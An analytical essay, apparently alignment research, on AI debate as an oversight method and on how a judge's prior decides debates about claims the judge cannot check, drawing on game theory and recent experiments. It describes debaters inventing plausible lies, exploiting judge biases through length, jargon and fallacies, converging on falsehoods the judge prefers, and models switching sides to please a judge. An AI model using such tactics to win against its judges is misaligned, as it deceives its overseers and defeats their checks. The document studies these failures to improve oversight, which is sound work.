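Krishna and Morgan (2001) found that adding a second expert helps if the two experts are biased in opposite directions and at least one of them is moderate. Suppose the first expert wants a lower dose than is best and the second wants 0.25 more than is best. The listener follows the first expert unless the second objects by proposing a dose at least 0.5 higher than the first expert's.

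If the best dose is 0.3 and the first expert reports it truthfully, the second expert has no reason to object. The second expert prefers 0.55, and objecting would lead to a dose of at least 0.8, which is no closer to 0.55 than 0.3 is. If the first expert says 0.2 instead, the second objects and gets 0.7. The first expert, who wanted a low dose, would have gotten 0.3 by telling the truth. So the first expert tells the truth, and the same reasoning applies to any best dose below 0.5.

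The threat of an objection works only if the second expert is moderate. If the second expert wanted 0.5 more than is best, an objection would have to ask for at least 1 more than the first expert's figure, which would be off the scale unless that figure were zero. Krishna and Morgan define an extremist as an expert who prefers one end of the scale to the best decision, whatever the best decision is. They prove that two opposed extremists convey no information, at least in equilibria where a higher best dose never leads to a lower decision. They call this the crossfire effect, after the American television programme *Crossfire*, which set a right-wing extremist against a left-wing one. Debaters who want only to win are extremists by this definition.

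Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. If the listener has to decide more than one thing, two experts can usually be made to reveal everything, however strongly their interests conflict with the listener's. For example, suppose a minister sets the budgets for schools and roads. One adviser wants too much money for schools but agrees with the minister about roads, and the other wants too much for roads but agrees about schools. The minister should ask the first adviser about roads and the second about schools. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested this in the laboratory with two advisers and two yes-or-no facts, and found that listeners could extract more information with two advisers than with one.

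Debate does not meet the condition for this. An earlier version of Battaglini's paper shows that, for a standard form of preferences and simultaneous reports, the experts' biases only need to not lie along the same line. If they do, as when one adviser wants too much money for schools and the other too little, the minister can trust both about roads but neither about schools. A and B want opposite verdicts on a single question, so there is no other question on which the committee could trust either of them and so settle this one.

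Opposed interests are only part of the problem. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study persuaders whose interests are as opposed as those of debaters, but who run experiments instead of making claims. A persuader chooses which experiment to run but cannot fake the result. If there are two possible states of the world and the persuaders care at all about what the listener believes, the listener learns the truth in every equilibrium.

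Limited proof can also be enough. In *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), Lipman and Seppi consider speakers in settings such as trials, lobbying and political debates who, like AI debaters, care about the decision and not about the facts themselves. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they find that a listener who knows only that the speakers want different decisions needs "surprisingly little provability" to reach the truth. The hospital committee has no proof at all, so the conflict between A and B does not help it.

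### What breaks the limit

A penalty for lying changes the debaters' incentives, even if it is too small to stop all lies. Suppose a debater gains 1 by winning and loses 0.3 by lying, perhaps because somebody will audit the report later. The committee announces that if only one debater makes a claim about strokes, it will side with that debater. If they contradict each other, it will side with A slightly less than 30% of the time.

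When the report contains no such finding, A would have to give up 0.3 to lie, for a less than 30% chance of winning, so A stays silent and B wins. When the report does contain it, B still gains by lying, and A wins nearly 30% of the time. The committee is now always right about safe drugs and right about nearly 30% of dangerous ones, for an overall accuracy of almost 93%. If lying means giving up more than half the value of a win, the committee can do better still by tossing a coin whenever the debaters contradict each other. Neither debater would then gain by lying, and the committee would always be right.

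Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, analyses a richer version with two opposed, perfectly informed speakers who lose more by telling bigger lies. The listener learns only part of the truth in that version too. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places models of this kind between two older approaches, one in which speakers can withhold facts but not lie and another in which they lose nothing by lying.

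Lying may also be harder than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent numbers that fit together, while a truthful debater can read them from the report. Suppose that one invented account in five contains a contradiction the committee can spot, and that true accounts never do. If the committee followed its prior unless it caught a debater in a contradiction, it would identify 20% of the dangerous drugs without rejecting any safe ones, and its overall accuracy would be 92%.

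For this to work, a debater has to be worse at lying than at telling the truth. A general difference in skill between the debaters doesn't help the committee, because if B is more persuasive than A, B will win more often whether or not B is right. The advantage of telling the truth may also shrink as debaters train, since an AI system that loses because of contradictions can learn to avoid them.

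The limit also fails if the disputed claim is tied to facts the judge can check. If a finding of extra strokes would have forced the manufacturer to print a warning, the committee can look for the warning, and B's denial becomes harder to maintain.

Finally, v describes debaters who play as well as possible against the judge's rule, but real debaters may not. A liar might miss a chance to copy the truthful side, or give up too early. So judges in an experiment can improve on their priors, as the people in the study by Carro and colleagues did, without contradicting the derivation.

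Imperfect play does not always favour the truth. In early trials of their 2026 experiment on training with debate, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic soon dominated by writing at great length, because the judge preferred longer texts. They limited how much the critic could write, and they think that with current models and methods, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The first debater to discover a preference like this gains an advantage whether or not it is telling the truth.

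## How the judge's prior picks the winner

When the debaters' claims about the trial report cancel out, the hospital committee still has to name a winner. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the trial found extra strokes, so it picks B, who says the trial found none, over A, who says it did. How often such verdicts are right depends on where the 10% came from.

### Where a prior comes from

The committee could arrive at 10% in several ways. It could use a base rate, for example that five of the last fifty drugs of this kind raised the risk of stroke. It could consider how well the claim fits its other beliefs. If the drug has no known effect on blood pressure or clotting, it seems unlikely to cause strokes. Or the committee could start from the answer it expects. If it thinks companies seldom bring a dangerous drug this far, it will doubt any particular danger.

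*Judging Truth* (Brashier and Marsh) reviews psychological research on how people decide whether a claim is true. It finds that they rely on base rates, on feelings such as how easily they take in the claim, and on whether the claim matches what they remember. All three make people more accurate in daily life, but they are less useful to the judge of a debate.

Most of what people hear is true, so they lean slightly towards believing whatever they are told. This broad base rate doesn't help the committee decide a debate, because it favours A's claim and B's denial equally. The committee needs a base rate for claims like A's, and it may have only a few similar drugs to estimate it from.

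Ease is a reasonable guide to facts that people repeat often. Someone who has heard Argentina's capital named will have heard the right name more often than any particular wrong one, so the right name feels familiar. But nobody on the committee has heard what a confidential report contains. If the claim about strokes feels familiar, that may only be because newspapers often run stories about dangerous drugs. Familiarity can even help the wrong side. In one experiment that Brashier and Marsh describe, people who had read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open were more inclined a week later to believe that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed.

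Whether people believe a claim also depends on who makes it and how it is worded. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* notes that people believe experts more readily than other sources, but this gives a judge no reason to prefer either debater when both are copies of the same model. Their wording may still influence the judge. People are more likely to believe that 61% of German women are dissatisfied with their appearance than that 39% are satisfied, although the two statements amount to the same thing.

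So the committee is left mostly with memory, meaning what it already knows about drugs, strokes and companies.

### When the claim and the answer favour different debaters

A judge has one prior for the final claim and another for the answer to the original question, and the two can favor different debaters, as they did when Alice claimed that none of the patient files recorded a stroke. Suppose the committee should reject the drug if the trial found at least one of ten harms, such as strokes or liver damage, and the committee gives each harm an independent 10% chance. The chance that the trial found none is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the committee starts out about 65% sure that it should reject the drug.

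A now says that the trial found extra strokes, and B denies it. The committee decides for B if it considers how likely extra strokes are, and for A if it considers how likely the drug is to be harmful.

As with the files, the committee has to allow for how A chose the claim. Suppose A names a harm the trial found if there is one, and otherwise invents one of the ten at random. A will then name strokes one time in ten whether or not the drug is harmful, so the committee should still be 65% sure that the drug is harmful. Since A invents a harm only when the trial found none, the claim about strokes is now also 65% likely, although it was 10% likely before A picked it. A committee that always decides for A in such debates will be right 65% of the time, while one that always decides for B because each harm is unlikely by itself will be right 35% of the time. If the question had been about strokes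 from the start, 10% would have been the right figure.

Experiments also show that people's broad and narrow beliefs match only loosely. Carro and colleagues asked people first about a general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then about a specific statement that depended on it. The two answers agreed in 67% of cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 initially judged 64% of specific claims correctly, and sceptics 62%. Someone who believes in masks can still be wrong about how well a homemade cloth mask compares with a surgical one. So we may not be able to predict much from a judge's general outlook about which way they lean on the specific claim where a debate ends.

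### Right on average and wrong about surprises

A judge is calibrated if 10% of the claims they consider 10% likely are true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is about the most one can ask of a judge who can't check anything, but a calibrated judge can still reject true claims that seem unlikely. The hospital committee accurately put the chance that a drug was dangerous at 10%, and it was right 90% of the time, but it still accepted every dangerous drug.

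More knowledge would help the judge. Suppose a calibrated judge thinks each of 200 claims is 40% likely to be true. It rejects them all and gets 120 right. If it then learns enough pharmacology to split them into 100 that are 10% likely and 100 that are 70% likely, it will accept the second group and get 160 right. But this improvement comes from learning pharmacology, which the judge could have done without listening to a debate. The judge is also still wrong about the 10 unlikely claims that are true and the 30 likely claims that are false.

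Octopuses have three hearts, which Brashier and Marsh give as an example of a surprising truth. A judge who knows a fair amount about animals, but not about octopuses, will reason that nearly all animals with a heart have just one. This sensible reasoning favours the debater who says that octopuses have one heart.

A judge can also be calibrated about everyday claims and badly wrong about the ones that get debated. People tend to ask for help with questions they find hard, and experimenters look for falsehoods that sound believable. Carro and colleagues deliberately wrote false statements plausible enough to compete with the true ones. In their main debate condition, only 41% of people picked the true statement before the debate, so their priors were less accurate than random guessing.

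### Belief bias and five proposed remedies

So far the judge has reasoned well from a prior that may be wrong, but Irving and colleagues worried about judges whose beliefs make them reason badly. A single debate follows only one line of argument, so the honest debater may have to rely on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. A judge with belief bias may then reject a valid argument because its conclusion seems wrong.

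The theorem about PSPACE suggests to them that, once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do in practice. They don't know whether people are that good. In case people are not, they propose five remedies:

- Take a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges.
- Give more weight to better judges. Earlier psychological studies could partly predict belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
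- Change the instructions or the circumstances. People score higher on some science tests when the instructions direct them to what is known instead of what they believe. The evidence on time pressure is mixed.
- Find out which questions people judge badly, and don't rely on their verdicts there.
- Train the judges, or give them practice.

Most of these remedies would help a judge to follow an argument. Suppose B argues that the trial was large, that it found no extra strokes, and that the drug therefore can't double the risk of stroke. A trained and open-minded judge will see that the conclusion follows from the premises, but still has to decide whether the trial found extra strokes, and training can't help with that. Only the fourth remedy suits a claim the judge can't check. The committee could recognise that the debate depends on a sealed report and decline to treat its own verdict as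 evidence. This would leave the question unanswered, which is better than a false assurance but not what the committee wanted from the debate.

Instructions don't always remove even ordinary biases. Brashier and Marsh report that people still find repeated claims truer after being explicitly warned about the effect. Irving and colleagues also expected skilled debaters to try to influence the judge's belief bias. They thought this would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

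### Experiments that record beliefs before the debate

Experimenters cannot tell what a debate adds to a judge's prior unless they ask what the judge thinks before it starts. Rahman and colleagues did this with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims drawn from 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

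Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Mainstream judges did far better with debate than with consultancy, which made them less accurate. Consultancy also improved sceptics' accuracy, and the further advantage of debate was too small to rule out chance.

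An opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting judges who were already right. When a lone consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started out right, the judge gave up the correct view 51% of the time. Debates changed far fewer correct opinions. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debates moved the judge from right to wrong, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Debate corrected firmly held mistakes less often. Of the judges who started out wrong, it corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with strong confidence. We would expect this pattern if judges weigh the arguments against a prior. The debaters also cited reference sources that the researchers had supplied, so the judges had more evidence than the debaters' own claims.

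Carro and colleagues came closer to the case of a judge who cannot check by telling participants not to consult the internet, chatbots or books. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about one of ten little-known developments, such as exascale computing or mirror life. Each copy spoke three times, in at most 100 words. The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, including 92 in the main debate condition, and more than 75,000 judgments from AI judges. Some AI judges gave their own opinions, and the researchers told others to hold a correct or mistaken general belief.

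| Judge and condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People with a correct general belief, debate | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People with a mistaken general belief, debate | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, own opinion, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, own opinion, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, own opinion, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |
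| Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned belief, debate | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, assigned belief, debate | 52.3% | 50.8% |

People improved by 16 points with debate and not at all with consultancy, though consultancy raised their confidence more. Even after a debate, people with a mistaken general belief were wrong more often than right. A separate group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate, but with so few people the difference could be chance.

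Among the AI judges, debate clearly helped GPT-5.2 when it gave its own opinion and clearly harmed the small model Gemma-3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but the drop could be chance. These judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, so most of the judges had little room to improve. When judges were assigned a belief, debate often strengthened it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6% with a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception, improving from 4% to 20% with a false belief.

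It's hard to say how much the assigned beliefs reveal about real priors. The model was told to answer from a given perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept to the false belief may have been following the first instruction. But AI judges also give a lot of weight to opinions in their instructions when they haven't been told to play a part. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examined AI judges that could use tools to check the work they were judging. A single sentence reporting an earlier verdict overturned a substantial number of correct judgments for every model and on all five datasets. When the judge would otherwise have been wrong, the sentence corrected its verdict 30% of the time.

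### Why people improved without looking anything up

If debaters play as well as possible and the judge can't check anything, a debate cannot make the judge more accurate than the best rule that ignores the debate. Yet the people in the study by Carro and colleagues became a good deal more accurate, even though they couldn't look facts up.

The judges' accuracy rose partly because it started so low. Their first choices were right 41.3% of the time, so tossing a coin would have brought them to about 50%. Reversing every first choice would have brought them to 58.7%, slightly above the 57.6% they reached after the debate, though nobody could have known in advance that this was a good rule. The rise therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the judges learned anything from the speeches. They might only have become less attached to a misleading first impression.

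The changes of mind are better evidence. If the speeches had been uninformative, judges who were right should have switched about as often as judges who were wrong. In the debates, 4 of the 38 judges who started out right changed their minds (11%), compared with 19 of the 54 who started out wrong (35%), a difference that is unlikely to be chance. In consultancy the figures were 44% and 41%, about what one would expect if people were equally easy to persuade of true and false statements. Judges who start out right may also know more and so be harder to persuade. But people with mistaken general beliefs were slightly more confident beforehand than people with correct ones, so a lack of confidence probably doesn't explain why so many judges who started out wrong changed their minds.

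In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, which is higher than they could have reached by keeping or reversing all their first choices. So judges in both experiments seem to have learned something from the debates.

One likely reason is that Carro and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model with no training in winning debates. They assigned it a statement and did not tell it what the judge believed. They also required the dishonest debater to stay consistent with a false general position, which sometimes made its job very hard. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater brought up Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater had to maintain that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic airliner, and replied that "You cannot ban something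 that doesn't functionally exist." A debater free to choose its own lie would probably not have chosen one that a plane as well known as Concorde contradicts. Training the debaters to win, as Kenton and colleagues did, might remove this advantage.

The Concorde debate also shows that judges could test some of the arguments against memory and common sense. Many people have heard of Concorde, even if they know nothing about American aviation policy. Most of the topics were public facts connected to many others. For example, the claim that scientists have never confirmed a planet outside the solar system conflicts with years of news reports about such planets. By contrast, one pair of statements concerned the consultancy McKinsey's prediction of how many quantum computers there would be in 2030. Hardly anyone would know that prediction, although a judge might remember that quantum computers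 already exist. The contents of a confidential report have fewer connections to public facts, so the committee should expect less help from common sense.

A third possibility is that the model, which its makers had tuned to be truthful, lied less convincingly than it told the truth. But judges are poor at noticing dishonesty from the way someone speaks, and Brashier and Marsh report that most people detect lies barely better than chance. If the false arguments were weaker, the cause is more likely their content than their tone.

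The experiment can't separate these explanations, but another one could. Debaters would argue about invented records unrelated to anything the judge knows, both before and after being trained to win. If judges did better than their priors before the training but not after it, unskilled lying would be the main explanation. If they did no better than their priors even before the training, the improvement in the existing studies probably came from memory and common sense.

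### When the manner of arguing tips the verdict

A judge with no strong prior may be swayed by how the debaters argue. Liu and colleagues measured this with 369 people, each of whom read one of their detective-story debates and knew the story only from what the debaters said. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, without changing the facts of the story. They made the speeches longer, added jargon, added logical fallacies, or repeated an early piece of information to anchor the judge.

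These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They helped accusations against guilty and innocent people alike, so the effect did not depend on whether the accusation was true. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. It may also overstate the effect of a typical rewrite, because Liu and colleagues first tried the debates on six AI models and kept a rewritten version only if it moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

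Only 30% of people correctly identified the side using such a technique, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That result is encouraging for a detective story, where the debaters had to stick to the facts, but in a dispute about a sealed report the liar can invent the physical evidence too.

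Judges also tended to side with whoever spoke first. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit opened, and 41% of the time when the other debater did. But the study used only four stories, and the same side always opened within each story, so the difference could come from the stories rather than the order. Carro and colleagues had their debaters speak simultaneously because their earlier work had found an advantage for the *second* speaker.

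An effect of 8.6 points matters most when opinion is evenly divided. Moving from 50% to 58.6% multiplies the odds by about 1.4. If jargon and length had the same effect on the odds in the hospital committee case, and 10% of possible judges would otherwise have sided with A, they would raise that share to about 14%. A would still lose with about 86% of judges. The way a debater argues can settle a close case, but it will seldom overcome a strong prior. If both debaters learn the same tricks, neither gains a lasting advantage, but the prior still favours the same side.

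### Whether several judges help

The first remedy that Irving and colleagues suggested was a majority vote. A well-known argument for it is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which Kohli (2026) explains in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows. Nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time.

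The same arithmetic makes a majority less likely to accept a surprising truth. If each of the nine has a 30% chance of believing it, the majority accepts it only 10% of the time. Voting makes the more common opinion on each question win more often, whether or not it is true.

If the hospital committee hands each case to one member, and a tenth of the members are convinced that the drug causes strokes, it catches 10% of the dangerous drugs and is right 82% of the time. If three members vote instead, at least two of them have to be convinced of the danger, which happens about 3% of the time. Accuracy rises to 88%, but the committee catches only 3% of the dangerous drugs. With nine members, accuracy approaches 90% and the committee catches about one dangerous drug in a thousand, because a larger vote more reliably follows the opinion that most members share.

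Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three. After the debate, the majority was right in 62.5% of panels, and in 65.3% when the votes of more confident members counted for more. Individuals in the conditions the panels were drawn from were right about 59% of the time after the debate. The theorem predicts about 63% for three independent voters with that accuracy, so simple voting helped about as much as predicted. Before the debate, individuals were right about 48% of the time and panels 43%. With so few panels, this difference may be chance, but the theorem predicts that voting makes things worse when most voters are mistaken.

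Discussion did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups of two to four who talked after the debate. It could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because correct majorities gave in to a mistaken member. When the copies did not have to agree, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time.

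Seven AI judges with different underlying models and assigned personalities improved from 58% to 64% through discussion, while seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and personalities together, so either could have caused the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven had no reliable effect.

Other work from 2026 suggests why larger AI panels disappoint. Kohli gave nine models from seven families a set of language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to fail on the same items. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

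effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Human annotators' errors overlapped less, giving them about 4 to 6 effective votes.

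More capable judges may share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built on smaller models counted as about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only about 1.4 independent votes. Adding smaller models to a panel of leading ones roughly doubled its effective number of independent votes, but on one dataset the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than those three leading models alone because the added models made more mistakes.

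Asking one model repeatedly helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that taking five samples from a small model instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. For models of that family, the correlation between errors on the same task was at least 0.94. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

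None of these studies measured judges' priors about facts they could not check. The overlap may well be greater for such facts, since models trained on much the same text will probably rate the same claims as plausible. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share. To get trusted answers about confidential trial reports, someone would first have to open a few of the reports.

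An answer that fools one AI judge may therefore fool the whole panel. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied a model that learned to give AI judges convincing wrong answers, and concluded that larger or more varied judges don't solve the problem when checking an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It tested a single model with no opponent, so a debater who points out the error might still help. The paper recommends that judges commit to their own answer before seeing the candidate's. This works when the judge can solve the problem, but if the question is about a sealed report, the judge can only write down its prior.

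## How a dishonest debater chooses a plausible falsehood

The hospital committee thinks the debater's claim about extra strokes is only 10% likely to be true. If the trial did find extra strokes, an honest debater has to make that claim anyway, while a dishonest one can look for a harm that the committee would find easier to believe.

Suppose the trial found no serious harm, but the committee will reject the drug if it believes the drug caused any. The packaging warns that the drug makes people drowsy, so the committee thinks it 60% likely that more elderly patients fell and broke a hip. A dishonest debater arguing against the drug would therefore win by lying about broken hips, but not by lying about strokes.

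The liar's false claim has to support the liar's answer. The committee would readily believe that some patients had headaches, but it wouldn't reject the drug for that. The claim must also be one the committee can't check, and it must not contradict anything the committee can check. If a public register shows that no patient in the trial went to hospital, claiming that patients broke their hips is a bad choice. Among the false claims that remain, the liar does best with the one the committee finds most plausible.

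Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to penalise lying heavily, but the judges typically decided strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie.

A dishonest debater can try to avoid being caught by changing a single detail of a true statement. Carro and colleagues wrote several such falsehoods for their 2026 experiment. One true statement said that a machine called Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, and the false version said petascale, which is a thousand times slower. Another true statement said that the pandemic prevented astronomers from making a new image of a black hole in 2020. The false version said that the research stopped because of the pandemic and a perceived lack of progress. A judge who remembers the pandemic will find both versions believable.

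### How much a larger choice helps

Suppose a liar has thought of n false claims that meet these conditions. Suppose also that the plausibility of each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The best claim has a plausibility of at most x only if all n do, which happens with probability x<sup>n</sup>. From this one can work out the average:

average plausibility of the best claim = n ÷ (n + 1)

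On average, the judge gives a single claim a 50% chance of being true, the most plausible of four claims 80%, and the most plausible of nine 90%. If the opponent can only deny the claim, the judge will side with the liar whenever the claim seems more likely than not. The chance that at least one of n claims seems more likely than not is 1 − (1/2)<sup>n</sup>, which for four claims is 15/16, or about 94%.

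Ruling out some of the claims makes little difference unless very few remain. A liar with eight claims has a 99.6% chance of finding one that seems more likely than not. If the judge's evidence excludes four of them, the chance falls only to 94%.

These figures overstate the liar's chances, because they assume that false claims seem as plausible as true ones. A judge who knows something about the subject will usually find false claims less plausible. Suppose that the plausibility of all claims, true and false together, is spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that the judge is calibrated. False claims then average 33% and true claims 67%. Only a quarter of false claims seem more likely than not, and a liar with four false claims to choose from has a 68% chance that at least one of them does.

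### When the honest debater can choose too

The honest debater may also have a better reply than a denial. If the drug is safe, the report may contain several true facts that suggest so, such as normal blood tests or few falls. Suppose each debater supports its answer with one claim the judge cannot check, and the judge sides with the debater whose claim seems more plausible.

If plausibility is unrelated to truth, every available claim is equally likely to be the most plausible. A liar who has n claims to choose from then beats an honest debater who has m with probability n ÷ (n + m). The last column of this table gives the liar's chance of winning against the calibrated judge.

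| False claims to choose from | True claims to choose from | Liar wins if plausibility is unrelated to truth | Liar wins if the judge is calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 39% |
| 8 | 1 | 89% | 51% |
| 20 | 1 | 95% | 66% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 8% |
| 20 | 4 | 83% | 25% |

With a calibrated judge, giving both sides the same number of claims to choose from helps the honest debater, whose chance of winning rises from 83% with one claim each to 92% with four. To gain an advantage, the liar needs many more claims than the honest debater has. The liar will often have them, because a liar can invent claims while the honest debater can use only what the report contains. The honest debater is worst off when the true answer is surprising, because the facts that support it tend to be surprising too.

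Real claims are rarely independent. If the committee trusts the manufacturer, every allegation of harm will seem unlikely, so having twenty to choose from hardly helps a liar more than having one. If all four of a liar's claims share the same plausibility half the time, and are independent otherwise, the liar's chance of finding one that seems more likely than not falls from 94% to 72%.

Having many claims to choose from also helps the liar less when only one of them can be true. In a detective story with a single culprit, the suspects' probabilities add up to 100%, so at most one suspect can be above 50%, no matter how many suspects there are. The formula suits claims that could all be true together, such as claims about separate harms.

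The honest debater may also be tempted to lie. A debater arguing for the true answer gets the same reward for winning with a false claim as with a true one. Michael and colleagues report at least one debate in which the person defending the right answer decided it was best to lie. If training rewards only the verdict, both debaters may end up choosing claims just because they are plausible.

### What a judge who expects this should believe

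Even a calibrated judge has to allow for how debaters choose their claims. Suppose honest and dishonest debaters are equally common, and both bring claims the judge considers 70% likely. Of 200 such claims, the 100 from honest debaters are true and the 100 from dishonest debaters are false, so the judge should give each claim a 50% chance of being true.

If only one in ten debaters who allege a harm is honest, the chance that an allegation is true is 10%. A committee that kept its first impression of 70% would decide for the accuser every time and be right in 10% of debates. If it instead accounted for dishonest debaters choosing plausible harms to allege, it would return to its prior about the drug, decide against the accuser, and be right in 90% of debates.

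By Bayes' rule, a claim's plausibility counts in its favour only if honest debaters are more likely than liars to make a claim that plausible. If liars always make plausible claims and honest debaters do not, plausibility counts against a claim. For example, suppose the committee thinks there is a 30% chance that the trial found liver damage, a 10% chance that it found extra strokes, and a 60% chance that it found neither. Debater A always alleges one of these harms, and names the real one if there is one.

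If A always invents liver damage when the trial found nothing, then in 100 debates A will allege liver damage 90 times and be right 30 times. A will allege strokes 10 times and be right every time, because A never lies about strokes. The committee should therefore believe A about strokes but not about liver damage, even though strokes seemed less plausible. But once it does, A will start to lie about strokes instead.

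This stops only when both lies work equally well, which happens if A invents liver damage in 45 of the 60 debates where the trial found nothing, and strokes in the other 15. Claims of liver damage are then true 30 times out of 75, and claims of strokes 10 times out of 25. Both are true 40% of the time, the same chance the committee gave to the drug being harmful before anyone spoke. The committee therefore learns nothing from which harm A names, and must rely on its prior about the answer.

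To make this correction, a judge needs to know how common liars are and how they choose their claims. The judge can't learn this from figures on how often ordinary claims are true, and a committee that never sees the confidential reports can't learn it from experience either.

A liar can benefit from the judge's errors even when they follow no pattern. Suppose the committee's estimates are right on average but each is randomly a little too high or too low. The claim it rates highest will tend to be one it has overrated, so a liar gains a consistent advantage by picking that claim. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that a protocol can overcome noise in human answers by sampling enough of them. Consulting more people doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares, however.

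### When both debaters argue for the same falsehood

If debaters choose their own answers, a plausible falsehood may go unopposed. Suppose the drug is harmful, but the committee would pick "safe" over "harmful" 80% of the time whatever the debaters said. If both debaters give the same answer, each wins half the time. A debater whose opponent says "safe" therefore wins 50% of the time by also saying "safe", but only 20% of the time by saying "harmful".

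| | Opponent says "harmful" | Opponent says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by saying "harmful" | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of winning by saying "safe" | 80% | 50% |

Saying "safe" gives a debater a better chance of winning whatever its opponent does, so both debaters will say it. The committee then sees two experts who have read the report and agree. It would see the same thing if the drug were safe and both debaters were honest, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. A debater that told the truth instead would lose more often, unless it could prove what it said.

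Agreement of this kind is common when debaters are free to choose their answers. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that two debaters who each proposed an answer to a mathematics problem would often present "essentially the same solution", then agree or argue about superficial details. The shared solutions may well have been right. To get meaningful disagreements, the researchers had to switch to a format in which one debater criticises the other's solution.

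Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether four models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) would choose the answer they believed or the one the judge was likely to accept. They asked each model for its view on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion several times, in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. They then told each model that it had to persuade a judge, described a judge likely to disagree with it, and let it choose a side. For instance, a model that put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

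The models often abandoned their own view and took the side the judge seemed likely to prefer. When the researchers did not describe the judge, the models rarely changed sides. The difference was statistically significant for every model, with or without an opponent. Claude and Gemini changed sides more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models did so more often with one.

These models were not trained to win debates. An instruction to persuade and a description of the judge were enough to make them adapt. But the questions had no correct answers, so the models could take the judge's side without asserting a falsehood. A model may be less likely to misreport a clinical trial than to change its position on a dilemma.

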